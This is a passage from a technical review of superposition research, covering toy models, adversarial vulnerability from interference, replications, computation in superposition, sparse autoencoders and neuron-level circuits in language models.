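In their models, interference often helped. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so "December" raised the output for "Christmas". When "December" appeared alone, the negative bias and the ReLU could cancel the false signal. The benefit was especially clear for "Beatles", which the network hardly reconstructed when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

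This also changed the geometry. With 200 hidden dimensions, words clustered by meaning, with verbs in one region and sports in another. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. They explain that storing d features separately, with the ReLU filtering out interference, requires the squared lengths of the feature directions to total about d. Exploiting correlations requires a total of only about m, the number of hidden dimensions, so weight decay favours using the correlations.

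The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because January appears more often with February and December than with August. Researchers had already found such circles in language models, and pentagons and antipodal pairs give no reason to expect them. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the network produced a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. It used antipodal pairs when it had six to ten dimensions, and gave each feature its own dimension when it had twelve.

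These results extend the findings of Elhage and colleagues more than they contradict them, since the 2022 experiments had already shown correlated features settling side by side and merging. The new results change how typical that behaviour seems. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout without a ReLU could recover at least half of the variance, a modest standard, for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU, so the network still had to filter out interference for most of the words it represented. Circles can also form without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues found one in a network trained on modular addition, where the inputs were uncorrelated and the calculation needed sines and cosines.

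Correlations also affect whether two training runs arrive at the same arrangement. Strongly correlated data can produce nearly the same mixtures of features in every run, so comparing runs may not reveal polysemantic neurons, as it could if each run combined features at random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten models on each kind of data and measured how well the angles between class directions agreed across models. With six classes in two dimensions, the agreement was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when classes were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, agreement was still 0.80 when correlations linked all the classes.

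### Interference as a weakness

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues suspected a connection with superposition because interference gives an attacker more ways to change an output. The output for feature 1 depends only on x₁ when there is no superposition, but with superposition, small changes to many other features can add up and affect it too.

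"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks that changed inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Searching for attacks by following the gradient worked badly on very sparse data, because the gradient is zero wherever a ReLU outputs zero. The paper instead calculated the most effective attack on each feature directly from WᵀW and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

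The definition of D helps to explain why. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, an input change of length λ can move output i by at most λ times the length of row i of WᵀW. When Wᵢ is a unit vector, the squared length of that row is exactly 1/Dᵢ, so the largest squared error an attacker can cause is λ²/Dᵢ. This error is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for one with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon.

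Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks that changed the input by as much as 80% of its length. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes a stronger view, reporting that in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. Toy models suit this test because their true features are known, which is necessary for measuring superposition exactly. But the results can't settle how much superposition contributes to the weakness of real image classifiers, whose true features are unknown.

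### Replications and what carried over

Several researchers reproduced the storage experiments from an early draft, writing their own code, and the paper printed their comments. Others followed after publication.

| Researchers | What they reproduced |
|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | The basic results, the phase diagrams and the plot of dimensions per feature |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The basic results and the phase diagrams |
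| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | The basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities and the jumps during training |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the basic graphs, and plots from very small models consistent with the geometry and training results |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Several results, before testing ways to reduce superposition |
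| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | The basic results and the experiments with hidden neurons |

Schiefer was also on the original team, so that replication was not fully independent. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, which suggests that the exact borders depend on the ReLU. The basic effect is about as secure as an experimental result of this kind can be, and one can confirm the two-feature case by hand. Researchers now use the model to test other methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses it to check a technique for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, because the correct answer, one mechanism for each column of W, is known in advance.

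The replications don't show whether larger networks behave the same way. Elhage and colleagues expected larger networks to show superposition, to have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps to show the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training.

The 2022 conclusion that a linear model never uses superposition depends on how the output is scored. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein fed 100 features through two dimensions with no ReLU and counted the error on only one target feature per input. Other features could be active too, at up to a tenth of the target's maximum strength. In one such network, 31 features produced the highest output in their own position when presented alone, and with sparser inputs more than 50 did. Researchers who commented on the post objected that this makes the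 task too easy, because the scoring doesn't penalize outputs for features that are absent. The objection is right for reconstruction, where avoiding those false outputs is most of the difficulty. But a network that only has to pick out the strongest feature could tolerate far more overlap than the 2022 model suggests.

Guo and colleagues kept the original scoring but scaled up to 10,000 equally important features. In narrow models, some features had directions of nearly equal length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished the features beforehand. Wider models represented more features, until they represented all of them. With an average of 50 features active at once, this had happened by a width of 350. The models used superposition at every width tested.

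The trade-off from the two-feature case explains this well. Ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any width, while the interference from representing it falls as the model gets wider, roughly in proportion to 1/m once every feature has a direction. Guo and colleagues estimate that the changeover comes at a width proportional to E · log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Bounds from compressed sensing have the same form. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model correctly identifies which features are active under related conditions.

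The small shapes do not seem to persist at this scale. In a version of the model where all directions had to have the same length, Guo and colleagues found that the interference on a feature closely followed a bell curve when the model was narrow. Many small overlaps would add up to such a curve, whereas antipodal pairs would cause strong interference on a few features and none on most. This supports the doubts Elhage and colleagues had about their geometry, but the tradeoff between benefit and interference still holds.

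Guo and colleagues also let some features occur more often than others. The networks represented the common features first, gave them more room, and had to be wider to represent every feature. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, the division between represented and ignored features stayed clear for values of α up to about 1. At α = 2 it disappeared even in narrow models, and the lengths varied continuously from common features to rare ones. Word frequencies in natural language follow this kind of law with α close to 1, so if features behave like words, a language model may not divide them cleanly either.

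## Toy models with neurons: when features line up with them and when they share

The storage experiments could not show why some neurons are polysemantic, because the hidden layers of those models had no neurons in the strict sense. Rotating those layers does not change the outputs, so when five features form a pentagon, it is arbitrary whether any of them lines up with an axis. Elhage and colleagues therefore built two more models in *Toy Models of Superposition*, both with a ReLU on the hidden layer. The ReLU gives that layer a privileged basis, which let them study which features get their own neuron.

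### Ten features and five neurons

The first model is the storage model with one extra ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each row of W now contains the weights from the features to one neuron, so a researcher can read W directly. Elhage and colleagues used 10 features and 5 neurons, and made each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks often got stuck in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 networks for each solution they showed and kept the one with the lowest loss, though typical solutions were often similar.

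| Density p | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features in the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As the features became sparser, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, and the most important features kept their own neurons longest. The shared neurons usually worked as a code. At the lowest densities, each of the ten features had its own pair of neurons, which used every possible pair of the five neurons. At a density of 0.12, one of the four shared neurons separated important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature used two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature used one. Elhage and colleagues found no simple description of the code at 0.15.

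The code for three features in two neurons shows a weakness of the model. Suppose features A, B and C have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A activates both neurons, B only the first and C only the second. When B is active at strength 1, the hidden layer is (1, 0), and reading it back with the same weights gives 1 for both B and A. A bias of −1 on A's output removes the false signal, but A's own output is then 2 − 1 = 1 at full strength and 1 − 1 = 0 at half strength. Without the hidden ReLU, B would produce (1, −1), and A's output would be 1 − 1 = 0 without a bias.

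The hidden ReLU only makes the task harder, because it doesn't help a network copy its inputs. Elhage and colleagues distrusted the model for this reason. When they gave the hidden neurons biases, the networks learned positive biases that kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect. When they removed the biases but used many features, the networks simulated a bias by averaging over the features. Elhage and colleagues kept the model tiny partly to prevent this. The model shows that neurons dedicated to one feature and neurons shared by several can form in the same network, but the task that produced them was artificial.

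### Absolute values for 100 features

The second model needs its hidden ReLU. Each feature is now zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, one handling positive values and the other negative values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Networks with three features and six neurons learned to do this. Elhage and colleagues then used 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features a pair each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the 21st was about a hundredth as important as the first.

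At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons represented features of low importance, and at 0.01 there were more of these, although many neurons were still monosemantic. At 0.001, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. The researchers judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, using plots of its weights.

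Many neurons in the middle of this range had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the neurons of language models, including those with SoLU. They called the resemblance suggestive, which seems right because a very different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

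They also worked out how one of the less sparse networks shared its neurons. In ordinary sharing, a neuron might have incoming weights of 1 and −1 for features a and b, and outgoing weights of 1 to both outputs. Each feature then registers on the other's output as strongly as on its own. The network instead used what they called asymmetric superposition, with incoming weights W = [2, −1/2] and outgoing weights [1/2, 2]:

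h = ReLU(2a − b/2), adding h/2 to output a and 2h to output b

| Input | h | Added to output a | Added to output b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Both features get the right value on their own outputs. Feature b now disturbs output a by only 0.25, but feature a disturbs output b by 4, which would be much worse than ordinary sharing if nothing corrected it. A second neuron corrects it by responding to a and strongly inhibiting output b. If it subtracts 5, for example, output b receives 4 − 5 = −1, and the final ReLU turns this into 0. The network still makes errors when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, the first neuron adds 5 to output b and the second removes 5, so output b is 0 and the contribution of b is lost completely. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when such inputs are rare. A few other weights didn't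 fit this account, and Elhage and colleagues thought they acted as small biases that apply only on some inputs.

### Capacity as a budget

In both models, important features tended to have their own neurons and less important ones tended to share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained this as the division of a limited number of dimensions among the features. They called each feature's share its capacity, Cᵢ. It is algebraically the same as the dimensionality Dᵢ from the storage experiments, so it ranges from 0 for an ignored feature to 1 for a feature with its own dimension. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

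Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that the weights can produce any division of the total capacity among features. If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, moving some capacity from the second to the first lowers the loss. At the best division, a little extra capacity would therefore reduce the loss equally for every partly represented feature. The reduction would be smaller for an ignored feature. It may be larger for a feature with its own dimension, but that feature already has the maximum capacity of 1. Several features can each end up with part of a dimension if the reduction shrinks as a feature's capacity grows, but if it increases, each feature gets a full dimension or none.

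To obtain exact results, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network whose neurons square their inputs. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network outputs the sum of its squared neurons plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If k is their kurtosis, the expected loss with the best bias is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

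The left-hand sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the right-hand sum is interference. Kurtosis multiplies only the former, so features with heavy tails make interference relatively cheap. For k > 3, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The constant λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Take two neurons, a kurtosis of 9 and four features with the importances below, for which λ is 1.

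| Importance | Capacity | Gain from a little more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.625 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.625 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |

One neuron can represent the first feature while the other represents the two middle ones. The second neuron then computes

(0.71x₂ + 0.71x₃)² ≈ 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃² + x₂x₃

The unwanted product x₂x₃ is zero unless both features are active. The two middle features contribute 1.25 to the loss in this arrangement, compared with 3.125 if the neuron represents one of them perfectly and ignores the other.

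When k is at most 3, its value for a bell curve, gains never shrink and sharing never gives a lower loss than picking the most important features. For a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and spread evenly around zero when it is, k is 1.8/p, so sharing starts to help when p falls below 0.6. This happens to be close to the density threshold of 4/7 for two equally important features in the storage model, though the tasks differ.

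The squaring network's output is the squared length of the hidden vector plus a bias, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The exact results therefore explain how many features share the available dimensions, but not why a feature would line up with a neuron. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU and GeLU, which do have a privileged basis. All three versions switched suddenly between ignoring a feature and fully representing it when sparsity was low, but changed gradually, with features sharing dimensions in between, when sparsity was high.

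In the storage model, by contrast, features often stuck at a capacity close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair. Scherlis and colleagues traced this to how features divide into blocks, interfering within a block but not between blocks. The storage model forms many small blocks, while their own model puts all the partly represented features into one large block. With small blocks, the axes can be rotated so that each mixes only a few features, but with a large block, most axes will mix many features whatever the rotation. How hard it is to untangle polysemantic neurons may therefore depend on the task and architecture as well as the number of features.

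### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

This analysis describes the best solution, but training may not find it, and several solutions may be equally good. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that networks with the same loss can have very different neurons.

A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, each active on one input in 64 on average, into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a hidden layer, usually of 1,024 neurons, and had to recover the features. In this design the number of neurons can vary independently of the number of inputs. Two other tasks used the same compressed inputs. One required the network to produce a different random compression of the features, and the other required it to recover their absolute values.

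To measure how close a neuron came to responding to only one feature, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.9. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored more than 0.999.

On the recovery task, training with a higher learning rate produced many more monosemantic neurons without measurably changing the loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

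This suggested a way to produce monosemantic neurons at any learning rate. Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, low enough that no neuron fired. A network can't learn in that state because every gradient is zero, so they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned the shrinking off halfway through training so it wouldn't affect the final solution. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic even at very low learning rates. The method also worked for the second task. Networks that computed absolute values also needed a higher learning rate or slower shrinking, and on that task the more monosemantic solutions had lower loss.

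A negative bias helps because the compressed inputs are full of interference. A weak signal for a feature is more likely to come from other features than from the feature itself, so the network performs better by ignoring it. A typical feature with one neuron produced almost no output until its strength reached about 0.4. For features with two neurons, the second neuron added another bend in the output at about 0.8 rather than duplicating the first. Above that point, the signal was reliable enough for the network to output nearly the full strength. When features were four times rarer, interference was less common and the two bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

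Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. These neurons had positive biases, and there were 33 of them with 32 input numbers, 65 with 64, and about 130 with 128. Together they computed an almost linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its input. A linear function of 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the count apart from the small excess. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain how the most polysemantic networks worked, although those networks did the task equally well.

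### What clean neurons cost

In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, adding an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the hidden activations, easily removed superposition but raised the loss. They expected the loss to rise much more in real language models, because those models represent many things that are extremely rare in text. They gave themselves as an example, since their names presumably appear much less than once in a million tokens.

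The equal losses that Jermyn and colleagues found don't contradict this. Their main experiments had twice as many neurons as features, so the hidden layer didn't need superposition. The experiments do show that a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that a layer needs superposition, since training can produce one even when a monosemantic solution has the same loss.

They also varied the number of neurons, comparing networks that started with negative biases to ordinary ones.

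| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with negative starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No measurable difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Jermyn and colleagues concluded at one point that more monosemantic networks performed no worse, even with fewer neurons than features, but the middle row suggests they performed slightly worse. A layer of 128 neurons also can't give each of 512 features its own neuron, even if some of its neurons are monosemantic, so the remaining features have to share neurons or go unrepresented. Feature frequency matters too, as almost no monosemantic neurons were left when an average input contained about twice as many active features as the network had input dimensions.

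Adding neurons lowered the loss up to 512 neurons, and beyond that it mostly made the neurons cleaner. Each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a layer of 1,024 takes eight times as much computation as a layer of 128. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation. A well-tuned L1 penalty gave results similar to those of the negative biases.

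Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that computation limits a network, and that the number of neurons matters only because ordinary layers compute every neuron on every input. If a network computed only the neurons that fired, it could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones with almost no extra computation, because rare features seldom occur together. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this by running only a few blocks of neurons on each input, and Schug's sparsely gated layers come closer still. The toy results are therefore evidence that dedicated neurons require much more computation in a dense layer with many more features than neurons, but they don't establish this for every design.

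### Storing features and computing with them

Elhage and colleagues described the absolute-value network as computing in superposition, but later researchers set a higher standard. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, objected that the 2022 models either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, called the models' computation largely trivial and distinguished two ideas that the 2022 work had treated as one. In his terms, a network computes in superposition when it works on features that already overlap in its input. If it merely has fewer neurons than functions to compute, he calls this compressed computation. The absolute-value network does compressed computation, because each of its inputs and outputs has its own coordinate. "Largely trivial" fits the storage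 model but seems too harsh for the absolute-value network, which can't take absolute values without its hidden ReLU.

Hänni and colleagues proposed a more demanding task. The input is a list of features that are either on or off, with only a few on at once, and the network has to compute the logical AND of every pair. A simple solution gives each pair of features, x₁ and x₂, its own neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For 100 features, this solution needs 4,950 neurons.

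Their construction needs far fewer neurons when m is large. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether features 3 and 8 are both on, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these will fire wrongly, for example because features 3 and 20 are on. But if each connection exists with a small probability q, only a fraction q of the averaged neurons are also connected to feature 20, so the average stays close to zero. Hänni and colleagues set q to log²m/√d for a layer of d neurons, and proved that the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m. When the input features themselves overlap, the paper's figure is roughly m^(2/3) neurons. Errors would build up over many layers, so the construction for deep networks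 alternates the AND layers with layers that reduce the errors.

These results are about very large networks. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives q ≈ 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so about two thirds of the averaged neurons would also respond to any given third feature. Hänni and colleagues also proved that all these ANDs can already be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. That makes such computation more plausible, but it is also a reason for caution, because a property can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it.

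Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far such compression can go. They required inputs, neurons and outputs to be in superposition, and asked how large a network must be so that, for any list of M ANDs, some setting of its weights computes that list. Different lists need different weights, and distinguishing all the possible lists takes about M log M bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about M log M, and n at least about √(M log M). Leaving out constant factors, a million functions need more than 4,000 neurons. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to this limit. Storing a million features, by contrast, can take a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of a million, which is about 20 in base 2. The huge number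 of nearly orthogonal directions available, which had made superposition seem plausible, is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can compute.

### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows what some set of weights can do, but training may produce different ones. Newgas trained networks to compute all the ANDs of 100 features, with three features on at a time and usually 1,000 neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights took just two values, as in the theoretical construction, but neither was zero. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron responded to every feature.

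For any two features, this gives four groups of neurons. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring other features.

| Features on | Both weights 0.1 (P) | Only the first 0.1 (Q) | Only the second 0.1 (R) | Both weights −0.25 (T) | 4(P + T − Q − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
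| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. The other features add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. With different output weights, the same neurons can compute any other logical function of the two features. When Newgas had 10 or more features on at once, the networks started to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together. He also gave the networks separate inputs and a very large output matrix, so the experiment tests whether they can share neurons but not whether they can compute with overlapping features.

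Researchers disagreed about whether another example network computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues built a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Its average squared error per active feature was about 0.06, lower than the 1/12 (about 0.083) that a network would get by handling 50 of the features perfectly and ignoring the rest.

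Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the improvement came from unintended mixing between features in the task. The network's inputs passed through random directions that were not quite orthogonal, and a connection around the neurons carried the resulting mixture to the output. In effect, the target for each feature included small amounts of the other features, and the neurons lowered the loss by predicting this mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing. When they moved a network trained with mixing to a version of the task without it, the loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution.

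This criticism doesn't carry over directly to the 2022 absolute-value network, whose targets contained no mixture. That network also had biases and a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove negative interference. The 2025 network had neither. In the storage model, too, superposition did not lower the squared error without an output ReLU.

The choice of loss also mattered. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a version without the connection that had carried the mixture. With squared error, the network again learned only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. An error of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest has an average square of 0.5, and an error of 0.7 on every feature has nearly the same, 0.49. The average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24,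 so the fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had this effect.

On the fourth-power loss, ignoring half the features was about 28 times worse than the trained solution. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size, the network always output the second feature. They also kept the sets but replaced the trained weights with simpler ones, which raised the loss by only 13%. In this version, each feature had one incoming weight for neurons in its set and another for neurons outside it, and an approximate inverse of those weights, multiplied by a single scale, read out the answer. The trained network shrank its outputs to about 81% of the correct values, which reduces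 false signals on the many inactive features.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a small network trained to identify which items from a large vocabulary were present. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records a set of items by marking several positions for each one. The network used a few neurons for each item, approximately marked the neurons for any item present, and scored the items from those marks.

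Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main experiment gave every feature its own input coordinate, so it counts as compressed computation by Newgas's definition. They also squeezed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before the neurons received them, which comes closer to the stricter definition. The network again spread its error over all the features, though less evenly. With 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, it spread the error more evenly. In these two cases they checked only the errors, not the code inside the network, and they described the results as indications of superposition, not confirmation.

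## Whether neurons in trained language models fit the toy picture

If language models resemble the absolute-value networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, many of their MLP neurons should respond to several features. Strong activations of these neurons should come mostly from one feature, and weak activations from a mixture. Features that do little to reduce the loss, including many rare ones, should share neurons the most.

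Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers testing this picture have to decide how similar two things must be to count as one feature, how weak an activation is worth examining, and whether to judge a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the residual stream. Between 2023 and 2026 they made these choices differently, and their estimates of the share of interpretable neurons ranged from under 2% to about 90%.

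### Decomposing a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues ran the first large test in 2023, on the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their sparse autoencoder approximated each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and b is a constant vector. The feature's strength fᵢ(x) comes from a linear map of x followed by a ReLU. Training reduced the squared error of the approximation plus an L1 penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features were active at once. They used 8 billion activation vectors and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their detailed analysis concerned a run with 4,096, or eight features per neuron.

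The researchers set these numbers in advance, so the numbers don't measure how many features the transformer has. The evidence for the decomposition is that its features were easier to interpret than the neurons. The autoencoder's training didn't use the transformer's predictions, so the researchers could check the features against them. For example, a feature that is active on Hebrew text should also make the transformer more likely to predict Hebrew tokens.

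Bricken and colleagues wanted a feature's description to fit the inputs that activate it across a diverse dataset. The SoLU ratings had used the strongest activations, which can hide the other features a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's main feature occurs on one token in 1,000 and produces an activation of 10, while other features occur on one token in 100 and produce an activation of 2. The 20 strongest examples would all show the main feature, although it causes only about one activation in 11.

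Cammarata (2026) recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The typical autoencoder feature, by contrast, was interpretable. This fits the toy picture well, but it comes from one very small model. Features are more likely to share neurons in a layer of 512 neurons that has to help predict all kinds of text than in a layer with many thousands.

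### Weights that exist only because directions overlap

Superposition should also affect weights. If two layers hold features in overlapping directions, the connections between those features can't all be set independently, and some will be non-zero for no useful reason. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these "interference weights" by treating the storage model as a small circuit that copies each feature to its own output. An ideal circuit would have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to every other feature. The trained network's weights are WᵀW instead. When the features form a pentagon, each has positive weights to its two neighbours, although the task doesn't require those weights.

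Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight's observed and ideal values. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it alone does not increase the loss. They trained two copies of a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen a similar pattern when comparing how features affected next-token scores in two of the 2023 language models.

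In that toy model, keeping the large weights was enough to find most of the useful ones. This doesn't work for the base64 feature in the 2023 transformer, because its useful weights and apparent interference weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap by compressing 128 features into 16 dimensions and giving the network a random circuit to imitate, but they could not find a version in which the whole pattern remained after full training. They described the note as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in it.

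Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found a clear example in a trained transformer. The model could complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes it worse.

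This can happen because the model is too small to set each direct connection between tokens independently. Its table of these connections has about 16.8 million entries, one for each pairing of its 4,096 tokens. Each entry is a dot product between two vectors of 256 numbers, so only about 2.1 million numbers determine the whole table. Training therefore can't give every pair the right value, but an error does little harm if other parts of the model reliably offset it. This is good evidence for superposition in the residual stream because the table's rows and columns are ordinary tokens, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a neuron or on the quality of a learned dictionary.

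For the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. They wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. The resulting model had about 331 million parameters, up from 2.9 million. They measured how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether the change was helpful.

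Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so keeping only those would leave well over a hundred million in the full model. Turner and colleagues concluded that filtering out interference would not produce a readable model by itself, and that the tokens and features they used were probably not the best units.

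Neurons have this problem too, because connections between neurons in different layers also pass through the residual stream. Two neurons can each be easy to understand and still have a large but meaningless weight between them.

### Circuits made of neurons

In early 2026, Arora and colleagues addressed the question by studying how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" and compared its scores for "does" and "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to rank the model's internal units by their estimated effect on this difference. They then kept the highest-ranked units as a circuit, set the others to their average values, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. A circuit is good if the difference remains when all other units are set to their averages and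 disappears when the circuit's own units are.

Circuits made of MLP activations needed about one hundredth as many units as circuits made of MLP outputs. The outputs are just the activations multiplied by a matrix, but they are written in the coordinates of the residual stream. This comparison directly tests the 2021 argument about privileged bases and strongly supports it. It also affects how earlier comparisons should be interpreted, because researchers had often used MLP outputs as the "neurons" they compared with autoencoder features.

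Autoencoder features still had a small advantage until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect. The older method averages gradients measured at several points between two inputs, which is slow and can be noisy. The newer one holds attention patterns, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function fixed, and needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect circuit, counting a neuron separately at each token position. They made their final measurements on the unmodified model, so the simplification affected only which neurons they chose.

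A layer's neurons also account for all of its activations, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs them imperfectly. The part it misses can affect the model's behaviour without having an interpretation.

In another experiment, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by adjusting them. Each step involved several neurons, which is compatible with a feature having a direction across them.

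### What counts as one job

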